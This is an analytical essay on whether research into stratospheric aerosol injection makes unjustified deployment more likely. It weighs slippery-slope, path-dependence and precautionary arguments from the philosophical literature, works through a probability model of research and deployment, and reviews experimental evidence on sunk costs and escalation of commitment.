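# Does developing a high-risk technology make its deployment likely? Path dependence, sunk costs and the slippery-slope argument

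## The claim that research leads to use, and where it comes from

Some people oppose research on a dangerous technology even when they accept that the research itself would hurt nobody. Their worry is about what comes afterwards. Money, careers and institutions gather around a research programme, and on this view they carry the technology into use whether or not the findings favour it. The claim is a causal slippery-slope argument: a first step makes a later, worse step more likely. (A logical slippery-slope argument is a different thing, the charge that anyone who accepts the first step has no consistent ground for refusing the second.)

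Much of the recent debate concerns one proposal, stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). Aircraft or balloons would release fine reflective particles, or a gas that forms them, into the stratosphere. The particles would cool the Earth by scattering a little sunlight back into space, as those from volcanic eruptions sometimes do. Mount Pinatubo put about 18 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991. *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a Royal Society briefing, estimates that 1°C of cooling would take 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide every year. The particles do not stay up for long, so the injections would have to continue for as long as anyone wanted the cooling, perhaps for centuries. If they stopped suddenly, at least half of the warming they had masked would return within a decade. SAI could ease many of the harms of climate change if it were well coordinated,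 but a careless programme, such as one confined to a single hemisphere, could shift the tropical rains.

Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research* (2021), an environmental-law blog post, describes opponents of SAI research who are certain that deployment could never be acceptable and therefore find research pointless. Other opponents leave that question open, but argue that research sets off social processes that end in deployment even where unbiased assessors would advise against it. They usually direct this argument at outdoor experiments, however small, and not at computer modelling.

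The slippery-slope argument has to establish that research makes unjustified deployment more likely, where "unjustified" means that the reasons against using the technology outweigh the reasons for. Research comes before the use of nearly every modern technology, including vaccines, and that is not in itself a problem. If decades of study showed SAI to be clearly safer than the warming it offset, and governments then used it, research would have led to justified use. Critics therefore have to show that research makes use more likely even when the findings are bad or unclear.

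### Three stages and their borders

Here, research means finding out whether something can work, development means building a usable version, and deployment means using it at a scale where its risks are real. For SAI, running a climate model is research. Designing a particle and a system to deliver it is development. Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026), who work for the SAI developer Stardust, have published the safety and controllability requirements that guide their development work. Cooling the planet by half a degree would be deployment by any definition.

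Scientists can study how droplets form and clump using far too little material to measurably affect the climate, but they can't study the climate's response that way, because year-to-year variation in the weather would hide the effect of a small injection. According to one estimate cited by the Royal Society, a three-month experiment in the tropics would have to disturb the Earth's energy balance three times as much as Pinatubo did for scientists to detect the change confidently by satellite. A weaker injection would have a detectable effect only if it continued for years, and the experiment would then begin to resemble deployment.

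MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, quantified this trade-off in response to a claim that no test short of full-scale implementation could work. They ran twelve 500-year climate model simulations in which the sun's output rose and fell in cycles of 2 to 64 years, and measured how clearly the response stood out from natural variability. They found that even a ten-year test, with about a tenth of the forcing (the push on the planet's energy balance) that a doubling of carbon dioxide produces, could establish with 90% confidence that the temperature response was no more than 1.5°C above its estimated value. This bound is loose, and estimating the response to within 25% would take several decades even with a forcing of one watt per square metre, over a quarter of that from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The rainfall response would take longer still to estimate,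 and regional rainfall is what many people would most want to know about.

The claim about full-scale implementation was too strong. But MacMynowski and colleagues conceded that tests of this size could accurately be called "sub-scale deployment", and they suggested adding the test signal to a gradual ramp-up of the actual programme.

Research and deployment also overlap because research questions would remain after deployment began. Petchetti and Visioni (2026), in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, used simulations of five ways of injecting particles, all aimed at the same global temperature, and trained a statistical classifier to distinguish them using temperature, rainfall and sea ice. It could do so reliably only 8 to 14 years after deployment started. Learning from the climate record which regional pattern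 a strategy was producing would therefore take about a decade of deployment.

Proposals for a careful, staged approach explicitly link research to deployment. *From Particles to Policy* (2026) starts with "minuscule-scale trials" in which two or three states release tagged particles and try to recover and identify each other's. It presents these trials as a rehearsal for research governance, well ahead of any decision to deploy, and cites earlier proposals for moving from the laboratory to field tests and then to gradual deployment, with criteria to meet at each step. Whether those criteria would prevent a slide into deployment depends on whether people would really stop when they weren't met, which aerosol physics can't determine.

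### Jamieson's two reasons

The philosopher Dale Jamieson gave an early full statement of the worry in *Ethics and Intentional Climate Change* (1996). At the time, scientists discussed deliberately altering the climate mostly in the corridors at conferences. Jamieson called this intentional climate change and feared it might be a fait accompli before a serious ethical literature existed. He set four conditions for a permissible project: it must be technically feasible, its consequences must be reliably predictable, the result must be socially and economically better than the alternatives, and carrying it out must not seriously and systematically violate important ethical principles. He judged that no project then met them. He noted that virtually everyone claimed to agree that the world should not try to engineer the climate yet, but research was contentious.

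Jamieson granted that the case for research looks unassailable, since it is better to know more than less and research creates options for emergencies. But he objected that it takes resources from other research and diverts effort from preventing climate change. His most serious objection was that "researching a technology risks inappropriately developing it". In many cases, he wrote, "research leads unreflectively to development", without the clear-minded decision that people imagine between the two stages.

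Jamieson gave two reasons for thinking that research leads to use. One is a cultural imperative to do whatever can be done, which makes anyone who resists a technology look like a Luddite. The other is that a research programme often creates a community of researchers that acts as an interest group for the technology it studies. Its members are also the experts, and they frequently promise a rosy future, so decision-makers find their recommendations hard to resist. The social and ethical issues are then properly examined only after the commitment has been made. He took this pattern from medical technology, where he considered it well documented, and cited his own earlier work on the artificial heart.

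Jamieson's second reason, the interest group, is much better than his first, the cultural imperative. He offers no evidence for the cultural imperative and hardly any mechanism ("for whatever reason"). Saying that technologies get used because people believe usable technologies ought to be used comes close to restating what needs explaining. It would also lead us to expect more deployment than we see. In *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?*, Callies uses pharmaceuticals and nuclear weapons to show that research does not always lead to development, nor development to deployment. An interest group is easier to look for, because it consists of identifiable people with an incentive and a channel of influence. But Jamieson does not say how often research leads to use, and his "many cases" could be most research programmes or a memorable few.

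He still favoured research, though he called his enthusiasm lukewarm. He thought the world might reach a point at which altering the climate was the lesser of two evils. He supported research on the condition that ethical evaluation continued throughout, covering what to study, how much to spend and how urgently to proceed, instead of waiting until the science was complete. He considered the Human Genome Project, which spent four to six per cent of its budget on ethical, legal and social studies, an imperfect but useful precedent.

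That remedy, like the paper as a whole, fits the view that research strongly tends to lead to deployment, but that institutions can resist this tendency if somebody builds them early enough. Jamieson does write at one point that technologies often seem to have a life of their own that leads "inexorably" to deployment, but if that were literally true, ethical review along the way would be a waste of effort.

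### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, had already made a general version of Jamieson's complaint that scrutiny arrives too late. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, and Collingridge argued that this seldom happens. Early on, change is easy, but people know too little to justify it. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018).

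*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been simple to alter how people designed and used cars, but impossible to foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. The harms are now well known, but change is hard because technologies grow to depend on one another, so altering one means altering many.

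Collingridge thought that trying to forecast better was futile, and instead favored decisions that were "corrigible". A decision is corrigible if a mistake can be found quickly and cheaply, does little damage in the meantime, and costs little to undo. In practice this means keeping several options open and preferring many small installations to a few huge ones. Stratospheric aerosol injection would do badly by this standard, because the evidence would take a decade or so to arrive and stopping abruptly would cause rapid warming.

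Croy objects that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and deciding how much to spend requires some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be, which is the foresight Collingridge says nobody has. Croy thinks most technologies fall somewhere between having consequences nobody can foresee and having consequences people understand only when it is too late to act. An electric car in 1990 was new in a sense, but its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

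*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on four decades of risk regulation, concludes that the tension between knowledge and control is real but less disabling than Collingridge's starkest wording implies. New technologies often cause harm through familiar pollutants, which regulators understand before the technology matures. Forecasting was poor in civil aviation and nuclear power, but strong, redundant safeguards made up for much of that. The article also counts risks from research itself, such as those from the gene-splicing experiments of the early 1970s, among the better managed, because public funders can attach conditions, the scientists know one another, and a moratorium is possible.

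This offers only some reassurance about the research stage, because the risks in those cases were accidents during research. A laboratory that guards well against leaks may still give rise to a lobby for using the technology. The same article groups climate engineering with nanotechnology and artificial intelligence as diffuse, loosely defined technologies whose risks have been especially hard to manage.

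Collingridge's dilemma gives critics of research only mixed support. He claimed that a technology becomes harder to steer as it spreads, not that studying it causes its use. Without research, early attempts to control a technology remain uninformed. But if Jamieson is right about interest groups, doing the research helps bring together the people who will make later control difficult.

### Five routes from research to deployment

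Three concepts help explain why control gets harder. A process is path-dependent when its outcome depends on its earlier steps, including small or accidental ones. Lock-in is a state in which a technology or programme has become very hard to leave, even for a better alternative. The economist Brian Arthur built a well-known model of how competition between technologies can lead to lock-in. A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has already been spent and cannot be recovered. It should not affect later decisions, but people often let it, a tendency known as the sunk-cost effect.

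By the 2020s, writers on climate engineering were using "slippery slope" as a label for all of these mechanisms and others. Tang (2023), in *The Slippery Slopes of Climate Engineering Research*, complained that the discussion had become an unorganised set of causal mechanisms with little detail, which made the argument hard to accept and premature to dismiss. He sorted the mechanisms into five routes by which early research on SAI, or on another emerging technology, could lead to deployment.

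In the first route, research can make a technology cheaper and better, and the money already spent can make people unwilling to give it up. These two effects are worth keeping apart, because a lower price is a reason to use a technology, though seldom a sufficient one, while a sunk cost is no reason at all. The second route is normalisation, in which an idea that once sounded outlandish becomes an ordinary item on a ministry's agenda. Sometimes that happens because people have learned that their fears were exaggerated, and sometimes because they have merely got used to the idea.

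Tang's third route is through shifts in power, as when Jamieson's community of researchers becomes an interest group. The fourth is hype, in which inflated promises attract money and attention, which lead to more promises. Hype has the clearest link to unjustified deployment of the five, since by definition it goes beyond the evidence. The fifth is incremental progress, in which each experiment is only slightly larger than the one before, and no single step seems big enough to require a decision about the end point. The decade-long tests that MacMynowski and colleagues modelled, which blend into a gradual ramp-up, show how this might happen with SAI.

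Tang describes the routes as feedback loops that may look unlikely at present and that nobody can guarantee will occur. He argues only that they could occur, and that the future is too uncertain to rule them out for a technology as accessible and consequential as SAI. This justifies watching for them but does not establish how probable any of them is. A technology can also follow one of these routes without anything having gone wrong. Solar panels became cheap, familiar and politically well defended, with a fair amount of hype along the way, and few people regard their spread as a disaster. For each route, one has to ask whether it would help a bad technology spread as readily as a good one.

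Tang also distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse in this debate: a slippery slope is a process, and lock-in is a state in which such a process may end. Either can occur without the other. A government might drift into using a technology that it could still easily abandon, and a research institute might become almost impossible to close without ever deploying anything. From this distinction, Tang concludes that creating lock-ins in the short term is better than leaving feedback loops unchecked, and so recommends encouraging the right kind of lock-in. Tang seems to mean that a technology can become entrenched in an arrangement people have chosen. On that reading, a strict licensing regime that was very hard to dismantle would also count as a lock-in.

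## The argument premise by premise

Logical slippery-slope arguments are easier to answer than causal ones. In 1910 the logician Alfred Sidgwick described the logical kind as the objection that one step would commit us, if we were consistent, to another that is "plainly absurd or wrong". Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, calls this the earliest textbook account he knows of. Anyone can answer such an argument by pointing to a relevant difference between the two steps. With SAI, a person can consistently approve of running a climate model without approving of dimming the sun, because the two are obviously different even if the exact border between research and deployment is fuzzy.

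Pointing to that difference does not answer a causal argument. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh explains in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) that, because people in a society disagree, stopping later depends on whether other voters, judges and legislators will draw the line in the same place. People who say "we can always stop later" assume that the same "we" will be deciding. Volokh counts as a slippery slope any case in which one decision, A, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that other people will later make a second decision, B, that you oppose.

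He shows how this can happen without anyone reasoning badly. Suppose a city is considering video cameras on its street lamps. A fifth of voters oppose any cameras, a fifth want cameras without face recognition or a permanent archive, and three fifths want all three. Suppose 30% of each pro-camera group would vote no because of the expense. Plain cameras win with 56% of the vote, whereas the full system would have got 42%. A few years later, upgrading the installed cameras costs nothing extra, and 60% vote for it. The fifth who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about a system they oppose, although nobody changed their mind about face recognition or treated the first vote as a precedent.

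Knowledge can have the same effect as the cameras. Some people oppose a new policy only because they expect the government to bungle it, and a successful small trial removes their objection. People who oppose the policy in principle may therefore reason, as Volokh puts it, that the government ought not to learn how to do a bad thing efficiently. He adds that if a constitutional right reliably rules out B, people who fear B can safely support A. By the same reasoning, a credible bar on deployment would make SAI research easier for its critics to accept.

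Walton thinks Volokh's definition is too broad because it hardly distinguishes slippery slopes from ordinary warnings about bad consequences. He requires a sequence of steps, "drivers" that make each step harder to resist, and a grey zone in which the person taking the steps loses control at a point nobody can identify in advance. In his account, disaster is inevitable once control is lost. His model case is a father warning his daughter not to try heroin even once.

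Stancu (2026) notes in *Where do slippery slopes live* that philosophers still haven't settled on a definition of the slippery slope. Volokh's definition fits research on dangerous technologies better, because the scientists who start a programme are rarely the people who would deploy its product, and a critic can have a good case without claiming that disaster is inevitable at any point. But Walton is right to demand the intermediate steps. He discusses the complaint that letting doctors create babies with genetic material from three people was a first step towards "designer babies", and the reply in *The Economist* that approving one procedure does not automatically mean approving others. Walton calls this a stalemate until the critic explains what would lead people from approving the first to approving the second.

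### Serious reasons and decisive reasons

In *The Slippery Slope Argument against Geoengineering Research* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Callies examined the argument as critics apply it to SAI. His summary of the paper, *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?*, separates two versions. Both assume that research on SAI will lead to deployment and conclude that nobody should do the research. The "modest" version adds the premise that there are serious moral reasons against deployment, while the "decisive" version adds that those reasons outweigh all the reasons for it.

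Callies accepts that there are serious reasons against deploying SAI, such as its possible side effects and the hubris of attempting it. But the modest conclusion doesn't follow from them, because governments often face choices with serious moral reasons on both sides, and in a badly warmed world there might be strong reasons for SAI as well.

The decisive version would justify its conclusion if its premises were true, but Callies doubts both. He disputes the premise that research leads to deployment by citing the many drug compounds that never get past research and South Africa's decision to dismantle its nuclear weapons. On the moral premise, he agrees that there are decisive reasons not to deploy SAI now, but he knows of nobody proposing to do so. Critics need decisive reasons never to deploy it. Those reasons must come from SAI's effects, which may take more research to discover, unless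 SAI is wrong in itself, for instance because it is incompatible with democracy (a claim Callies and his co-authors doubt). He concludes that the argument can't support a moratorium, though it does show a need for oversight, such as a regulator that must approve each stage of the work.

His objections work against the argument as he states it. But "research will lead to deployment" is a very strong premise, and a critic who thought the chance was one in three could reject it and still be worried. The moral premise is also stronger than it needs to be. Critics can argue that the people in charge might use SAI even if it turned out to be unacceptable, which doesn't require knowing today that it is.

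### Insensitivity to reasons

The philosopher James Andow (2023) centres his reply, *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments*, on that conditional worry. Callies had not specified what "institutional momentum" meant but treated it as making deployment unavoidable, which Andow finds uncharitable. He says it would be troubling if the process leading from research to the decision to deploy were not sensitive enough to moral reasons against deployment. People support research partly in the hope that it will let them avoid a careless decision. But if the process is insensitive, researchers may never gather the bad news, or decision-makers may give it too little weight.

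Andow also has to explain why anyone would talk about slopes. Hugh LaFollette, in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, accepts that some slippery-slope arguments are cogent but advises people to avoid them in moral and political debate, because they are often fallacious and mostly make people fear change. Elsewhere LaFollette observes that nobody needs a slippery slope to explain why Frank shouldn't drop a Ming vase, since the vase will break. Similarly, if someone plants explosives above a Swiss village, fitting them with a month-long timer doesn't turn the avalanche into a slippery slope. On this view, people use the metaphor when the causal link is weak, and they would do better to weigh benefits and drawbacks.

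Andow answers that the metaphor can express a considered view about how to act when nobody can predict the outcome. He reconstructs the argument in three steps. First, a serious, unregulated research programme poses a credible threat of generating momentum of the insensitive kind, with catastrophic results. Second, the right response to a credible threat of catastrophe is to take precautions, which can include not doing what poses the threat. Third, nobody should therefore establish such a programme unless effective governance can counteract the momentum.

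This reduces what critics have to prove. In its 2022 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found "low agreement" on whether SAI research would create a slippery slope or whether regulators could control it later. Andow thinks the panel should instead have assessed whether the threat was credible. Experts can disagree about whether something will happen while agreeing that it is a real possibility.

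Andow doesn't defend any precautionary principle or claim that the threat is credible, and he says its credibility will depend heavily on the kind of research. In practice his position is close to Callies's, since both want regulated research. But Callies would let research go ahead while governments build the oversight it needs, whereas Andow's argument, if it succeeds, would hold back a serious programme until the oversight is in place.

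### Precaution against refusing research

Andow's whole reconstruction depends on the second step, a principle he states very broadly. It sets no minimum probability for a "credible" threat and does not account for the consequences of abstaining. Refusing to do research also poses credible threats. A government facing lethal heat or failed harvests might use SAI anyway, knowing little about how to do it. Or nobody might use it, and the world might suffer climate damage that a well-understood programme could have reduced. A principle that forbids every course with a credible threat of catastrophe would therefore forbid both research and abstention, so it could not help anyone choose between them.

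Legal Planet raises this objection and suggests that extreme precaution is appropriate only when an activity carries a significant risk of severe harm that nothing short of abstaining can reduce, and people are highly confident that the alternative is acceptable. SAI research meets neither condition. Nobody knows whether good governance could contain the risks, and few people who have looked at climate projections are confident that a future without SAI will be acceptable.

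A critic could propose a narrower principle, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Catriona McKinnon, a political theorist, argues that thinking about how to govern solar geoengineering should start from worst cases, because those who claim that simple policies could prevent a sudden halt to SAI assume heroic levels of global cooperation and trust. But the worst case without research may be a desperate, badly designed programme that stops suddenly, which looks at least as bad as the worst case with research. A principle that counted only the harms people cause, not those they fail to prevent, would favour abstention. But that principle would need its own defence, and it is awkward to apply to climate change, which people are also causing.

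The most defensible version of the argument is the conditional one in Andow's conclusion, which supports research only with safeguards against momentum. Even this version can turn into a ban. Legal Planet complains that some critics demand a binding international regime, with consultations that can veto individual experiments, before any research begins, and that the delay and cost would amount to prohibition. It also describes a double bind, in which critics say research will cause the feared misuse, but the only way to learn how likely that is would be to do the research and work on how to govern it. The bind is less strict than this, because the behaviour of governments and laboratories in past programmes is also evidence about momentum and can be studied without releasing any particles.

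### The difference research makes

Legal Planet asks in passing how much more likely the harms are if research proceeds than if it doesn't. The whole argument depends on this difference, which is the chance of unjustified deployment with research minus the chance without it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a technology has a 70% chance of being bad, so that using it would be unjustified, and a 30% chance of being good. If nobody researches it, there is still a 5% chance that somebody deploys it without knowing which kind it is. The chance of unjustified deployment is then 0.7 × 0.05, or 3.5%. If researchers study it, governments deploy it 60% of the time when it is good, and with some probability *q* when it is bad.

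| | No research | Research, *q* = 2% | Research, *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified deployment | 1.5% | 18% | 18% |
| Unjustified deployment | 3.5% | 1.4% | 14% |
| All deployment | 5% | 19.4% | 32% |

If *q* is 2%, research nearly quadruples the chance that somebody uses the technology but cuts the chance of unjustified use by more than half. If *q* is 20%, research makes unjustified use four times as likely. The dispute is therefore about *q*, and evidence that research tends to increase use can't settle it, because use goes up in both cases.

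Research makes unjustified use of SAI more likely only if *q* is higher than the rate of blind deployment, here 5%. The 70% figure doesn't affect this comparison because it multiplies both sides. Two people can therefore disagree about how likely SAI is to be bad and still agree about whether research makes its unjustified use more likely, but they need to agree on the rate of blind deployment. If a climate emergency would drive some government to use SAI untested a quarter of the time, research would make unjustified use less likely even with a *q* of 20%.

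The same arithmetic limits what Callies's counterexamples can show. When *q* is 20%, research still ends without deployment 68% of the time, so there would be many abandoned programmes to cite even if the critics were right. For the drug industry, we would need to know how many of the bad compounds reach patients, which we can't work out from the share of all compounds that drop out.

Andow's account also needs the comparison, because whether a process is "sufficiently" sensitive depends on what would have happened without it. At a *q* of 20%, governments are three times as likely to deploy a good technology as a bad one, so they are paying a fair amount of attention to the reasons. Unjustified deployment still goes up, because research has made them more willing to deploy in general.

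A higher chance of unjustified deployment might still be worth accepting, since research also makes justified deployment much more likely. If a bad deployment does as much harm as a good one does good, research in this example is worthwhile until *q* reaches about 29%, ignoring the cost of the research. If the harm is ten times as great as the good, the limit falls to about 7%, and it never falls below 5%, however much greater the harm. This comparison is a more usable form of precaution than a ban on credible threats, because it gives extra weight to catastrophe on both sides.

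### What could make *q* high or low

How much research affects the likelihood of deployment depends a good deal on the kind of research. O'Loughlin and Visioni, in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?* (2025), distinguish experiments that reduce uncertainty in climate models from feasibility tests, such as how high an aircraft can fly. An experiment on how particles grow and clump might reveal that SAI is worse than people had hoped, which would give governments a reason not to deploy it. A better aircraft makes both good and bad versions of SAI easier to deploy, much as Volokh's cameras made face recognition cheap. O'Loughlin and Visioni admit that the boundary is sometimes fuzzy, and one piece of work can serve both purposes.

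They also discuss a 2025 letter to *The Guardian* in which the climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann warned that even small trials could develop technology that somebody else, such as Trump or Putin, might deploy. O'Loughlin and Visioni reply that this warning risks obscuring the narrower scientific purpose of some experiments. Their reply fairly describes why scientists run those experiments, but it doesn't resolve the worry, because the people who decide *q* may have had no part in the research and no interest in its caveats.

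Later decision-makers also may not share today's standards. *The Intergenerational Transfer of Solar Radiation Management Capabilities and Atmospheric Carbon Stocks*, an economic study of whether one generation should develop SAI for the next, starts from the suggestion that future people may mind its side effects less. They could then interpret the evidence correctly and still make a choice that people today would call unjustified. It isn't obvious that today's judgement should prevail, since they would be the ones living with both the warming and the cooling.

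*Are there reasons against open-ended research into solar radiation management?* (Quaas et al., 2017) presents a formal model of this problem. In the model, different generations decide on research, emissions cuts and deployment, and research may reveal either that solar geoengineering reduces climate damage or that it does more harm than good. According to the Kiel Institute's *Climate change restrictions in research can be rational under specific conditions*, the present generation has reason to refuse research only if decisions are time-inconsistent and that generation has little "prudence". Time-inconsistent decisions are those in which later choices depart from the plan the earlier generation would have wanted. Prudence, in economics, is roughly the tendency to set more aside when the future is more uncertain.

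Wilfried Rickels, one of the economists involved, said that he would favour time-consistent decisions, that prudence is traditionally a virtue, and that these conditions support open-ended research. Critics of research would presumably favour such decisions too, but they object that governments don't make them. Rickels's preference is not evidence that governments will.

History offers some evidence about *q*, but it is hard to interpret. Volokh wanted to illustrate his mechanisms with real cases but largely gave up, because it is difficult to tell whether one legal change caused another or the second would have happened anyway. For example, gun confiscation followed gun registration in England, New York City and Australia. He thinks registration probably made confiscation easier, but he can't be sure it helped cause it. He also notes that refusing A can sometimes bring B about, for instance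 through a political backlash. Causation is also hard to establish in studies of past technologies, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the research.

### The same governments in both cases

With so little direct evidence, people tend to estimate *q* from their general opinion of governments. In *How to Argue about Solar Geoengineering* (2023), the philosopher Britta Clark argues that both sides often change that opinion partway through an argument. Supporters of SAI research often say the research is necessary because rich countries won't cut emissions fast enough, then assume that the same countries will use SAI responsibly. Critics often say that a rapid and fair energy transition is still possible, then assume that the governments capable of that transition would misuse SAI.

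Clark's example on the critics' side is a 2022 letter in which more than 60 scientists and academics called for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. They wrote that the current world order "seems unfit" to reach agreement on fair control of the technology, but that decarbonisation is feasible if the right steps are taken. Clark asks why a world order unable to manage solar geoengineering should be able to manage decarbonisation.

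Joshua Horton and David Keith, two leading advocates of research, have argued that SAI could help the global poor. The philosopher Marion Hourdequin objected that countries that neglect the poor when cutting emissions would be unlikely to put them first when running SAI. Clark thinks Horton and Keith can answer this, because they claim only that the poor might benefit as a by-product of rich countries' self-interest. But she adds that if rich countries act out of self-interest, we should also expect them to cut emissions even more slowly once they have a cheap way to stay cool.

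Critics can reply that SAI itself changes how governments behave, since less visible climate damage would make emissions cuts a lower priority. Clark finds this plausible but unproven. Some research suggests that the prospect of SAI strengthens people's commitment to cutting emissions, and SAI might free money for the energy transition by reducing the cost of disasters. She holds that anyone who is especially pessimistic or optimistic about SAI's political effects has to justify that view.

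Clark proposes assuming throughout that powerful people and organisations will keep pursuing what they take to be their interests. The choice is then between too little action on emissions without SAI, and even less action with SAI available to relieve some of the damage. She doesn't say which is better, but she thinks research isn't necessarily wrong just because it makes some future wrongdoing more likely, since the alternative also involves wrongdoing.

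Clark concentrates on emissions cuts but says her point also covers lock-in and premature deployment, and it applies to the example above. A critic who sets *q* at 20% because governments ignore evidence should reconsider the 5% as well, since such governments might also deploy an untested technology in a panic. If both figures are 20%, research does not make unjustified deployment any more likely. A supporter who sets *q* at 2% has to explain why governments too selfish to cut emissions would reject a cheap way to cool their own countries because it disrupted rainfall elsewhere. To keep *q* well above the rate of blind deployment, the critic needs evidence that research itself changes later decisions, for instance by making people reluctant to waste the money already spent or by creating a lobby they can't easily refuse.

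## Money already spent: sunk costs, rational and irrational

Spending money on research can make deployment more likely even if nobody is trying to avoid wasting it. Suppose a developer expects a technology to earn £70 million, and that it would cost £40 million to research and £50 million to deploy. The whole project would cost £90 million, so it isn't worth starting. Once somebody has paid for the research, though, only the £50 million remains to be spent, and spending that to earn £70 million is worthwhile. A developer who had paid for the research would lose £40 million by stopping but only £20 million by deploying.

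The developer makes no mistake here. The 40 is now a sunk cost, and rightly ignoring it is what makes deployment attractive.

Now suppose that deployment would also do 30 worth of harm to outsiders, whom the developer doesn't have to compensate.

| | Before the research | After the research |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 70 | 70 |
| Remaining cost to the developer | 90 | 50 |
| Remaining cost to society, including the harm | 120 | 80 |

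Finishing is now bad for society, since 80 is more than 70, but still profitable for the developer. Research has led to unjustified deployment even though everyone reasoned correctly.

A developer who foresaw all this would refuse to pay for the research, so the money might come instead from a government or foundation that doesn't need it back, or from a developer who underestimated the costs. If developers paid for everything themselves and forecast correctly, they would start only on technologies worth more than 90, all of which would be worth deploying after the research even with the harm included. Free research lowers their threshold to 50, so they will also deploy technologies worth between 50 and 80, which society would be better off without. These count towards *q*, the chance that people deploy a bad technology after studying it. Volokh's example of street-lamp cameras works the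 same way, because voters who would have rejected the full system at full price accepted it once the cameras were up.

The size of this effect depends on how much of the total cost goes to research. If the research cost 2 instead of 40, paying for it would lower the earnings developers need to go ahead only from 52 to 50, and they would have gone ahead with nearly all the same harmful technologies anyway. Small experiments therefore add little to the chance of deployment in this way, while an expensive development programme could add a lot. Developers would still drop the technology if the research showed that it would earn only 45, whatever the research had cost. A law that made them pay for the harm would also stop the project, by raising their remaining cost to 80.

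*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) quotes a nuclear industry executive who said that the trick was to get new plants under construction without the anti-nuclear movement knowing. By the time opponents challenged the licence, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and nobody in their right mind would stop the project. Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational, but the executive may not have been relying on anyone to make a mistake. A nearly complete plant costs much less to finish than a new one costs to build, so a government that looked only at future costs might well let it open.

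### Reluctance to waste

Developers subject to the sunk-cost effect go further and will pay another 50 to earn 45, because stopping would mean they had wasted the first 40.

Arkes and Blumer, at Ohio University, ran the classic demonstration of the sunk cost effect. They asked 48 students to imagine running an airline company that was 90% of the way through a $10 million project to build a plane that conventional radar couldn't detect. Another firm had then begun selling a radar-evading plane that was much faster and far more economical. Of the 48 students, 41 (85%) said they would spend the remaining $1 million. Another 60 students considered an employee's suggestion to spend $1 million developing such a plane from scratch, with the same rival plane already on the market. Only 10 (17%) agreed.

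Correct reasoning about remaining costs may explain part of this large gap. For another $1 million, the first group would get a $10 million plane, whereas the second would get a $1 million plane. Arkes and Blumer realised that the second plane might sound cheap and inferior, so they asked new students the second group's question with $10 million in place of $1 million. Again, 10 out of 60 said yes. This made the planes comparable, but the new group had to pay ten times what the first group still had to spend. No version offered a $10 million plane for $1 million without earlier spending.

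Arkes and Blumer considered some of their other experiments purer tests. In one, students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, could not return or resell either ticket, and expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more. Of the 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip. In another, people buying season tickets at the university theatre were randomly assigned to pay full price or receive one of two discounts. Over the first half of the season, those who paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, against 3.3 in each discount group. The groups did not differ significantly in the second half.

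*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) tested the effect with real money. 268 people each earned a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning $10 by counting letters in blocks of Latin text. They could then swap it, free of charge, for one with a 20% chance of the same prize, but 23% of them kept the worse ticket. Among 197 people who had been given the ticket without working for it, 7% kept it. So having worked for something does make people more likely to keep it, but the difference of 16 percentage points is far smaller than the one in the plane story.

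Arkes and Blumer's explanation draws on prospect theory, an influential account of how people choose under risk. According to this theory, each further loss hurts less than the one before. Someone who has lost $9 million feels the loss of another million less sharply than someone who has lost nothing, and so is more willing to gamble on winning it all back. People also hate to admit that they have wasted money, and they can put off admitting it by spending more.

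Sunk costs may affect forecasts too. When Arkes and Blumer asked how likely the plane was to succeed financially, students who had already spent money on it put the chance at 41% on average, and the others at 34%. The difference between a $10 million plane and a $1 million plane could account for some of the gap. But if officials also become more optimistic about projects they have paid for, the evidence that reaches decision-makers will be skewed.

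### Responsibility, time and effort

Nine years earlier, in *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had studied escalation of commitment, a related tendency to put more into a failing course of action, often to justify the decision to begin it. Staw found that business students who felt responsible for an earlier investment put more money into it after it had failed than after it had succeeded. *Vicarious entrapment* lists Staw's experiment among several in which people escalated less when they were not personally responsible for the original decision. These results suggest replacing the people in charge as a remedy.

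Attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a failure by Białek and colleagues in 2021 and a mixed result by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt in 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support. Arkes and Blumer's evidence on responsibility was equivocal. When the plane belonged to a company called Acme rather than the students' own, 64% of students still thought the company should finish it, while only 5% thought it should start one. Students were more willing to finish their own plane than Acme's, but a similar change to the ski-trip question made no significant difference. So new managers would probably share much of the old managers' reluctance to stop.

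The sunk-cost effect has held up better than Staw's result. A 2015 meta-analysis pooled about a hundred experimental comparisons and found an average effect of half a standard deviation. For decisions about whether to continue a project, the effect was 0.44, meaning a typical person who had already invested was keener to go on than about two thirds of those who had invested little or nothing. For decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, it was 0.58, though the difference between the two figures could be due to chance. Results varied widely between studies. Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro, for example, sold a water purifier to households in Zambia at different prices and found no consistent evidence that those who paid more used it more.

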